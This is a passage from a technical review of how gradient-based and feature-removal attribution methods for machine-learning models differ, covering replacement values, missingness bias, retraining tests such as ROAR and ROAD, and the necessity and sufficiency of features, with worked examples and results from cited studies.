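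They repeated the test with 20 random orders, as one would to estimate Shapley values. The total effect barely changed, with a standard error of 0.008 percentage points, but only 53 of the 176 groups improved the score in every order. The estimate of the joint effect was therefore precise, but each group's share of it remained uncertain. The result also depended on the model output being tested. Shuffling the same 189 groups made click-through predictions 3.8% worse on one measure.

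Arun and colleagues loaded the data and model once for all the tests, which cut the time for each extra test on three million examples from 45 minutes to 41 seconds. Retraining a model for a single set of features typically takes days. Neither test perfectly predicted live performance. For a search model with 111 features, sets of 32, 48 and 59 features all passed both the fixed-model test and retraining, but the trial with users ruled out removing the largest set, and Pinterest removed the set of 48.

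## What counts as removal, and how much does the choice matter?

A removal test measures the effect of replacing a feature's value with another, and the choice of replacement can change the size and sign of that effect and how the features rank. The replacement can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a model's response to those may have little to do with the missing information.

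### Ways to fill the gap

Suppose one pixel in a photograph of a panther has a brightness of 0.05, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the panther score contains the term 3(1 − brightness). The pixel contributes 2.85 to the score, and the gradient has a size of 3 whichever replacement is used to remove the pixel. Painting it black raises the score by 0.15, so the pixel seems to count slightly against "panther". Replacing it with a mean brightness of 0.5 lowers the score by 1.35, and painting it white lowers the score by 2.85. Blurring replaces the pixel with an average of its neighbours, which are also dark. If that average is 0.1, the score drops by only 0.15.

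Some methods fill the gap with a value from the data instead. They can draw it from any example, regardless of the other features, or only from examples that match the other features. Take a program that looks for errors in medical records. Its score is the gap in centimetres between a patient's height and the typical height for their age, and it flags a record if the gap is more than 30. Half the patients are 8 years old and 130 cm tall, and the rest are 40 years old and 170 cm tall. Both heights are typical, so every score is zero. These are the results of removing the age of one of the adults, if the typical height is 50 cm at birth and 170 cm for all adults:

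| Replacement for the age | New age | New score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 120 | Yes |
| Mean | 24 | 0 | No |
| Drawn regardless of height | 8 or 40 | 40 or 0 | Half the time |
| Drawn given the height | 40 | 0 | No |

The gradient for age is zero here because typical height doesn't change around age 40. This matches the results from two of the rules but not the other two.

The first rule produces a record of a newborn who is 170 cm tall, and the third sometimes produces one of an 8-year-old of that height. Even the mean gives an age that no patient has. This program handles such records sensibly, but a network trained without similar examples may not.

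Covert and colleagues argue that replacing a removed feature with values that are plausible given the other features is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This rule also keeps the inputs realistic, but it requires a good model of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to build for photographs. It also hides the effect of any input that the others can predict, such as the age in this example. Similarly, a generative model that fills in a dog's missing face may produce another dog's face.

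### When the replacement pushes the model towards a class

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and checked how ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified the results. As more patches were blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first.

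When the replacement itself pushes the model towards certain classes, Jain and colleagues call it missingness bias. This bias can make a good explanation look no better than a random one. They tested LIME, a method that removes regions of an image in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the results. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest flipped ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing random regions. LIME's rankings also depended heavily on the fill colour. Its top regions across eight colours agreed only slightly more than random choices would.

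Vision transformers avoid the problem because they process an image as a set of patches, so researchers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, predictions stayed stable even with large parts of the image missing, and LIME's rankings clearly beat random ones. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias, but it produced a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

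Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheaper correction. One of their examples is a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias as

Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where p_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, q_c is the share of ablated inputs, and the sum runs over the classes. The result is zero if the shares are the same. For two classes that are equally common among intact inputs, a value of 0.17 means that about 78% of ablated inputs go to one class.

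Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores. If z is the list of class scores for an ablated input, MCal computes Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the intact input. Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each fraction of features removed.

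The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost, which combines decision trees. On one image dataset, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with patches of the mean colour and 0.0088 with MCal. On one table dataset, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased the bias from 0.102 to 0.213, while MCal reduced it to about 0.00002.

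MCal often beat retraining the model on ablated inputs. Retraining left a bias of 0.0007 to 0.027 on the image datasets. But Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all removal rates usually did worse than retraining, and they suspect that much of MCal's advantage comes from using a separate correction for each rate. The bias measure compares only the overall share of each class, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Any explanation computed with MCal describes the model together with its correction.

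### When removing inputs raises the accuracy

Removing an unimportant input should leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, found that accuracy can rise instead. Their network read handwritten digits with an accuracy of 99.03%. They ranked the pixels of each image by the gradient of the loss, then replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the dataset's mean value:

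| Pixels removed | At random | Lowest by signed gradient | Lowest by absolute gradient | Lowest by gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 89.2% | 77.2% | 98.4% |

Accuracy rose only for the two rankings that kept the gradient's sign. The loss depends on the true label, so the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would help or hurt the correct answer. The lowest-ranked pixels by signed gradient were those where brightening would hurt. The mean value is dark in these images, so replacing those pixels with it darkened any strokes among them, which helped. When Subramanian and colleagues used the brightest value instead, the pattern reversed in a two-digit version of the task, and removing the lowest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy. The method can't improve a classifier in practice, because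 the true label of a new image is unknown.

A small removal effect therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores an input. The input may help some predictions and harm others, or the replacement may itself shift the score in a way that hides the loss. Checking the change in score for each example can reveal the first problem, and repeating the test with a different replacement can reveal the second. For comparison, removing random pixels here caused a drop of 0.6 percentage points at the 10% level, about the same size as the signed gradient's gain.

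### Retraining as a test of explanations

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked ones with the mean colour, and trains a new network on the modified training images. The lower the new network's accuracy on the modified test images, the better the ranking.

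An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining was therefore justified, because most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information.

On all three datasets, removing the top pixels by plain gradient or by integrated gradients did less damage than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad did no better. Two related methods, which average the squares of the noisy gradients or take their variance, did far better than random.

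Later work found several problems with the test, so these results are now historical. Hooker and colleagues had already acknowledged that the new network is not the one that produced the ranking, a problem that also limits DiffROAR. They argued that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. If accuracy doesn't drop, the new network may have learned to use redundant pixels instead.

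### The shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a perfect ranking puts first erases the object but leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can infer the class from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the ranking a bad score.

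They expressed this in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If C is the class, x′ the image after removal and M the shape of the hole, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the shape is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the shape itself gives about the class. The third is the information the shape would still add once the filled image is known. If the fill colour never occurs in real images, the hole is fully visible, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

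RemOve And Debias (ROAD) instead replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline of the removed region hard to detect. It doesn't need retraining and takes as little as 1% of the computation that retraining does. With ROAD, the rankings of explanation methods were also more consistent between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first.

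*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated 2026) proves that a ranking can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the model. In the paper's example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel. Half the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and the original ranking correctly puts the pixel each model relies on at the top. Removing the top pixel therefore eliminates the information about the label only half the time. A ranking that always puts the first pixel on top contains no information about the model, but it scores better because removing its top pixel always eliminates the information about the label.

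They found a similar effect in trained networks. Blurring an importance map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This seems to be because removing pixels by a blurred map takes out solid regions instead of scattered pixels. On photographs of 200 bird species, networks retrained with a random 90% of the pixels removed were 61.95% accurate. When the same area was removed as a single random rectangle, accuracy was 5.33%.

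This may also explain part of the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes ROAR's results to the signs of the attribution scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay in the image. These pixels often carry a lot of information. For example, a pixel on the object can raise the correct class's score but raise other classes' scores even more, which lowers the correct class's probability. The retrained network can still use that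 pixel to recognise the object.

Supplementary results from Hooker and colleagues are consistent with this. When they squared the gradients, which removes the signs, the plain gradient and integrated gradients both did slightly better than choosing pixels at random. The claim that gradients are no better than random therefore depended partly on how the test ordered negative values.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that a better ranking gives higher accuracy. To stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its final layer, which can be about 100 times as fast as full retraining. They also run the opposite test, removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores first. The area between the two accuracy curves measures how good the ranking is, and a random ranking should score about zero.

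| Network and dataset | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients did best on every network except the Swin transformer, where it was barely better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a long saturated stretch on the path from the reference, or cancellation between features. For example, if f = (x₁ − x₂)², with both features at 1 and a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of zero, although setting either one to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. Combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the path, gave scores of about 30 on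 both ImageNet networks.

Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they treat results in that order as evidence that the new test works. The test is therefore less convincing as independent evidence for that order. It may also favor integrated gradients, because it fills the gaps with the same reference values that integrated gradients uses, while the plain gradient uses none.

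### Optimising the removal curve directly

Many researchers still test rankings without retraining, using insertion and deletion curves. For a deletion curve, they usually start with the full image, remove pixels in order of importance, and plot the probability of the original class. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, they start with an empty or blurred image and add the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

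Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce rankings that score well on these curves. At each training step, their method, Ra-NEM, keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original prediction.

Each method's score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Averaged over four ImageNet networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, integrated gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294, the lowest of the nine methods. Ra-NEM came first on three of the networks and fifth on the other. On one network, the study also varied what replaced the removed pixels. RISE, another of the nine methods, covers random parts of the image and averages the results.

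| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The order is the same in every column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE is about three times as large when removed pixels are replaced with zeros as when they are replaced with a blur. Ra-NEM's high scores are unsurprising, since it trains on the quantity the test measures, with the same kinds of replacement. Any ranking that exploits missingness bias would score well too. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that optimising a removal test can produce rankings that change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model works.

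Even with a fixed replacement, two good rankings can differ. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, optimised the whole sequence of removals either to change the predicted class as early as possible or to preserve it for as long as possible. The pixels removed first to change the class were often not the ones kept longest to preserve it. In some images the evidence for the class was so strong that almost any part of it preserved the prediction, while in others the prediction was so fragile that removing almost anything changed it.

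### Matching the rule to the question

As of 2026, researchers have not settled on a single removal test. The choice depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Removal rule |
|---|---|
| What happens if a sensor fails and sends zeros? | Zero, in the fixed model |
| Why does this prediction differ from that for a typical value? | Mean |
| Does the fine detail in this region matter? | Blur |
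| How much does this model rely on the feature's actual value? | A value drawn regardless of the other features |
| What does the feature add to what the others already reveal? | A value drawn given the other features |
| Could a new model do without the feature? | Retraining |

The gradient's ranking can agree with one of these rules and disagree with another. If f = 3a + 2b and both features are 1, the gradient ranks a first. Replacing each feature in turn with zero lowers the output by 3 for a and 2 for b, so a still ranks first. But if the means are 0.8 for a and 0.1 for b, replacing each with its mean lowers the output by 0.6 for a and 1.8 for b, so b ranks first.

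The model and its gradient are the same in both tests, so a poor result in one doesn't show that the gradient is wrong. As in the earlier linear examples, multiplying each gradient by the displacement used in that test removes the conflict. For images, a fair comparison also needs a random ranking in which the removed regions have a similar shape, because removing a solid block can do far more damage than removing scattered pixels.

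## Does either measure show that an input was necessary for the decision?

A removal test shows that a feature was necessary only if the experimenter records whether the decision changed and reports which value replaced the feature's actual value. A gradient can't show this by itself, but dividing the margin by the gradient estimates how much the feature would have to change to flip the decision.

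### Necessary features and sufficient sets

A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it to a stated alternative value, with the other features unchanged, would change the decision. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their actual values keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take within a stated range.

Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that answers "yes" if

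0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5,

where both features lie between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the total is 0.55, which is 0.05 above the threshold. The gradient and removal both rank x₁ first by a factor of 4.5. But setting either feature to zero brings the total below 0.5, so both are necessary if the alternative value is zero. If the alternative is 0.6, only x₁ is necessary, because lowering x₂ to 0.6 still leaves a total of 0.51.

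Necessity and sufficiency can also be matters of degree. Here necessity is the share of a feature's possible values that would change the decision, and sufficiency is the share of the other feature's values that would leave it unchanged:

| | Gradient | Loss when set to zero | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 89% | 50% |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 11% |

In a second example, three yes-or-no features are all 1 and the rule is 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5. x₁ is necessary but not sufficient, since it contributes only 0.4. Neither x₂ nor x₃ is necessary, because x₁ and either one of them reach 0.5, but removing both changes the decision. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues call x₁ a "but-for cause" of the decision. They also count x₂ as an "actual cause", because it would decide the outcome if x₃ were absent.

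Some decisions have two grounds, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a bank blocks a payment if max(a, b) is above 0.5, where a measures how likely the card is to be stolen and b how unusual the amount is. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.1, and setting b to zero doesn't change it. Both measures rank a first, but either value is enough to block the payment, so neither is necessary. The bank would still block the payment if the customer proved that the card wasn't stolen, so an explanation should give both grounds.

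### How far would the feature have to move?

If the margin is close to linear in feature i, the distance to a flip is

distance ≈ margin / |∂(margin)/∂xᵢ|.

Suppose a lender's classifier declines an applicant with a margin of 0.6:

| Feature | Actual value | Gradient of the margin (size) | Change needed | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 per payment | 1.5 fewer | No, there is only one |
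| Income | £30,000 | 0.05 per £1,000 | £12,000 more | Yes |
| Years at address | 3 | 0.02 per year | 30 more | Not soon |

The missed payment has the largest gradient, but removing it only lowers the margin to 0.2, which leaves the decision unchanged. Of the three features, only income could realistically change the decision on its own. With more than two classes, a feature has a separate distance for each rival class, and the shortest one is how far the feature must move to change the decision.

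The estimate can be badly wrong if the slope changes along the way. In the earlier saturation example, f = 1 − exp(−5a) + 0.1b, with both features at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives a distance of 17.6 for a, but the true distance is 0.9. For the blocked payment, the formula makes the opposite error. It gives a distance of 0.4 for a, but b determines the output once a has fallen by 0.1, and no reduction in a unblocks the payment.

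Bounds on the slope give firmer answers. If the margin's slope never exceeds C in absolute value, moving the feature by less than margin/C can't flip the decision. If moving the feature in one direction always lowers the margin at a rate of at least c, the decision flips by the time the feature has moved margin/c in that direction.

The gradient can also reveal a dependence that removal misses. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that answers "yes" if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and ignores x₃. All three features are 1 and the replacement value is 0. No combination of removals changes the answer, so x₁ and x₃ both score zero. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₃, and raising x₁ by slightly more than 1 would change the answer. Computing this gradient requires access to x₁ − x₂, not just the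 yes-or-no answer. The paper's own method instead searches for a range of inputs around the actual one in which changing the feature is most likely to be both necessary and sufficient for a different prediction.

### Are highly ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues tested whether features were necessary or sufficient for a decision. They used programs that search for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different decision. For necessity, they let the program change only one feature and recorded how often it found a counterfactual. For sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let all the others change, and measured how far the success rate fell compared with a search that could change every feature.

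The study used 200 predictions from each of three datasets about income or credit. The rankings came from LIME and from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both methods compare outputs for altered inputs, so the results are more relevant to feature removal than to the plain gradient.

On the German credit dataset, which has 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three was at most 50% and often below 30%. Searches for counterfactuals almost always succeeded when they could change all the features outside the top three. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, but sufficiency was close to zero on two of the three datasets. On the third, a loan grade assigned by the lender dominated the predictions. Changing the grade alone was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its sufficiency was still below 20%.

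The necessity figures are low partly because of how the test works. It compares one feature with 17 others on the German data, and it often requires several different counterfactuals per prediction. A yes-or-no feature can supply only one, so its necessity can't exceed 25% when four are required. The low sufficiency figures are even less surprising, since few decisions depend on one feature alone.

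*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applied the same approach to data for assessing oil and gas prospects. In some cases, the features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were no more necessary or sufficient than those ranked lower.

### A different definition of necessity

The same words have other meanings elsewhere. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both through average predictions. Let f_S(x) be the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest come from a reference distribution. Let f_∅ be the average when all the features come from that distribution. If S′ is the set of features outside S, then S is

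- sufficient if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε;
- necessary if |f_S′(x) − f_∅| ≤ ε.

A necessary set is one whose removal returns the prediction to its baseline, which may not change the decision. In one brain scan, hiding every bleed that the necessary set marked lowered the predicted probability of a bleed to about 0.64, the model's output for an average image. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would still have classified the scan as showing a bleed.

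A sufficient set S and a necessary set T must share at least one feature if S stays sufficient when more features are added and f(x) and f_∅ differ by more than 2ε. If S and T had no feature in common, the features outside T would include all of S. The prediction from those features would then be within ε of f(x), because S stays sufficient, and within ε of f_∅, because T is necessary. That would put f(x) and f_∅ within 2ε of each other, which contradicts the assumption that they differ by more.

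Sufficient and necessary sets can still look very different. In the brain scans, sufficient sets covered one or two bleeds but never all of them, while necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed. In photographs of smiling celebrities, the mouth was sufficient for the prediction "smiling" but not necessary. When the mouth was hidden, a generative model kept filling in a smile to match the dimples and eyes. When the dimples and eyes were hidden as well, half of the generated faces had no smile. Integrated gradients and the other existing methods in the comparison often found small sufficient sets, but none reliably found small necessary ones.

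*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reason" in another sense, to mean a value that is absent but would have changed the decision, such as a higher income for a rejected borrower. Under the definitions used here, the fact that a higher income would have changed the decision is evidence that the actual income was necessary for the rejection.

### Flip rate and accuracy

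A feature can be necessary for the decisions about a few people and unimportant on average. Suppose that turning off a fraud flag for everyone would change 20 of 1,000 decisions. Accuracy could then fall by at most 2 percentage points, however serious the decision is for those 20 people.

The drop can be smaller because some flips correct errors. With two classes,

flip rate = (new errors + corrected errors) / N,

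accuracy drop = (new errors − corrected errors) / N.

| New errors | Corrected errors | Flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2% | −2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | None |
| 5 | 15 | 2% | +1 point |

Judged only by accuracy, the flag in the second row would seem to have no effect. Anyone using removal to study decisions should therefore also report the flip rate, preferably listing the two kinds of flip separately.

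Averaging the change in the margin doesn't solve this problem. If turning off the flag changes the margin by 3 in each of the 20 cases and not at all in the others, the average change is 0.06. A feature that shifts every margin by 0.1 without changing any decision would rank higher.

Shuffling the flag measures something slightly different from setting it to "off". If only those 20 cases have the flag, shuffling takes it away from nearly all of them but also gives it to about 20 others, so it could flip up to about 39 decisions. Setting the flag to "off" flips only the decisions that depended on having it.

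A change to an image can flip a classifier's prediction even if it is too slight to alter the subject. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter flip rate, which counts a flip only if it carries over to a second network trained to imitate the first. This helps to find meaningful changes, but a flip that affects only the first network is still part of how that classifier behaves.

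### The smallest change that flips the decision

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid replacement values. They look for the smallest change to a ranking's top features alone that flips the prediction. If that change is small, it suggests that the features are necessary. They then hold the top features fixed and look for the smallest change to the rest that flips the prediction. If that change is large, it suggests that the top features are sufficient.

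They compared rankings on 100 examples from each of three datasets. The figures combine results for different numbers of top features, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset and features changed | Plain gradient | Removal one at a time | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, top features (lower is better) | 91.7 | 104.4 | 193.8 |
| Handwritten digits, the rest (higher is better) | 88.0 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
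| ImageNet, top features | 45.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet, the rest | 27.1 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Yahoo Answers text, top features | 2.91 | 4.04 | 7.64 |
| Yahoo Answers text, the rest | 1.97 | 1.74 | 1.71 |

The gradient did better than removal in every row, and removal did slightly worse than chance in one row. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient did well because it doesn't assume a replacement value. Their removal test set pixels to black, so it could not detect the importance of pixels that were already black. A handwritten 1 can turn into a 4 or a 7 if white strokes appear to its left, so the empty space there is part of the reason for the prediction.

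However, this test favours the gradient by design. If the margin is linear with gradients gᵢ, the smallest change to the features in S that flips the decision has length

margin / √(Σ gᵢ²),

where the sum runs over S. The features with the largest gradients are then the best possible choice on both criteria. The search for the smallest change also follows gradients, so it may miss flips that lie beyond a flat region. The results support using the gradient to find small changes that would flip a decision, but they don't show that it identifies what would happen if a feature were missing.

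### A feature that only cancels noise

A feature can be necessary for a decision even if it says nothing about the label alone. Suppose one microphone records a signal z plus background hum n, and a second records only the hum:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n.

The label z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, n is an independent standard normal variable, and the inputs are x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

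| Test | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Error rate after setting the feature to zero | 50% | 16% |
| Error rate after shuffling | 50% | 24% |
| Covariance with the classifier's output | 1 | 0 |

The gradient and removal both correctly show that the classifier uses x₂. If z is 1 and n is −1.5, then x₁ is −0.5 and x₂ is −1.5, so f is 1. Setting x₂ to zero changes f to −0.5 and flips the decision, so x₂ was necessary in this case, even though someone who had only the second microphone could do no better than guess.

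Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. They proved that gradients, pixel removal and permutation importance all give x₂ some importance whenever the correlation isn't zero. They count this as a failure because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the label. The covariance in the last row meets that requirement in this example.

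Whether a high score for x₂ is a failure depends on the question. It would mislead a researcher looking for signs of a disease, but a score of zero would mislead an engineer deciding whether to unplug the second microphone. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that testing each feature's association with the label separately is not enough either. For example, if the label is "yes" when exactly one of two random switches is on, neither switch alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it.

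### Importance as predictiveness

*Rule of Thumb*, by Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, treats a feature as important if knowing its value helps to predict the model's output. If C(x) is that output, the method learns one function fⱼ for each feature so that

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

holds as well as possible for every subset of known features. The sum runs over the known features, G is the best guess with no features known, and F converts the total to a probability for classifiers. The importance of a feature's value is fⱼ(xⱼ). The method needs only predictions that the model has already made, so it never feeds the model an unrealistic input.

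Rawal and colleagues tested their method on a diabetes dataset they had altered so that age was uncorrelated with the diagnosis. The method gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They consider this an advantage for scientific discovery. The result doesn't show that SHAP and LIME were wrong about the model, which may still have used age in combination with other features.

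*Rule of Thumb* did better than SHAP and LIME on models built to hide their use of race or gender. These models behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create. In each of ten experiments, *Rule of Thumb* ranked the hidden feature first for at least 89% of predictions. SHAP and LIME did so for at most 5%, with one exception.

Even so, an input can predict the decision without being necessary for it. If a model uses input a and ignores input b, an exact copy, then b predicts the output as well as a does, but changing b has no effect. The method can also score attributes the model never received, such as political orientation in a test of résumé screening.

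It doesn't fully avoid the noise-cancelling problem either. In the two-microphone example, if the functions are linear, the loss is squared error and each feature is known half the time, the best fit is f₁ = 4x₁/7 and f₂ = −2x₂/7. The second microphone gets half the weight of the first, because it is useful whenever the first is also known.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's attribution alone is enough to tell how the model responds to changes in that feature near the actual input. Their theorems cover integrated gradients, SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the total change in output (completeness), and when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function.

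The theorems also assume that some reference inputs lie outside the region of interest and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including simple piecewise linear ones. Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For instance, if a test detects a behaviour in 80% of the cases where it is present, the test can be guaranteed to rule it out in no more than 20% of the cases where it is absent.

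A model f with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's actual value is 1, its reference value is 0, and f(1) = 1. Completeness makes the attribution f(1) − f(0). Since f(0) can take any value without changing how f behaves near 1, so can the attribution. If f rises steadily around 1 but f(0) = 3, the attribution is −2, even though raising the feature slightly raises the output. If f is flat around 1 but f(0) = 0, the attribution is 1, even though small changes to the feature have no effect.

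Such scores alone therefore can't support two common inferences, about whether raising or lowering a feature would help an applicant and about whether the output is sensitive to moderate changes in a suspicious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for small enough changes, or the removal of one feature at a time. But removal gives the same −2 and 1 in these examples, so it gives no more information about nearby behaviour.

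The theorems concern the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

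One proposed alternative to both measures is to query the model directly. If the model's slope never exceeds 1, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Checking whether an input was necessary relative to one stated alternative value takes only one extra query.

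That query establishes the classifier's decision only for the value it tests. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that counterfactuals provide no certain information about a continuous model's other outputs unless they come with some guarantee of stability. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of £42,000 would have been enough, that doesn't show that £43,000 would have been enough too.

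### When no part of the input is sufficient

For text, molecules and other inputs of varying size, a sufficient explanation may not exist. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, call a part of an input sufficient if every input that contains it gets the same label. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole first review is not sufficient for its label. They prove that every input has a sufficient explanation exactly when no input is contained in another with a different label.

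Nine of the ten datasets examined broke this condition. In SST-2, a collection of film-review phrases, 21% of the 66,973 entries were contained in an entry with the opposite label. That figure is high partly because the dataset includes many fragments of its own sentences. These results come from the datasets' labels, so they apply to any classifier that reproduces those labels, regardless of the explanation method.

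For table rows and images of a fixed size, the whole input is always sufficient for the decision, although pointing to the whole input explains very little. It is sufficient because no complete row or image contains another.

Many practical tests use a weaker standard, which requires only that the prediction stay the same when parts of the input are deleted. An explanation that meets this standard always exists, but it can be uninformative. If a classifier correctly classifies a network of points and lines as having no loops, any single point meets the standard, because deleting points and lines can never create a loop.

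## How large is the disagreement in trained models?

In trained models, measured agreement between gradients and removal ranges from almost complete to none. Few studies compare the plain gradient with removing one feature at a time. Most multiply the gradient by the input, or use a removal method that changes many features at once, such as LIME or SHAP. Many report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

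### An early test with groups of features

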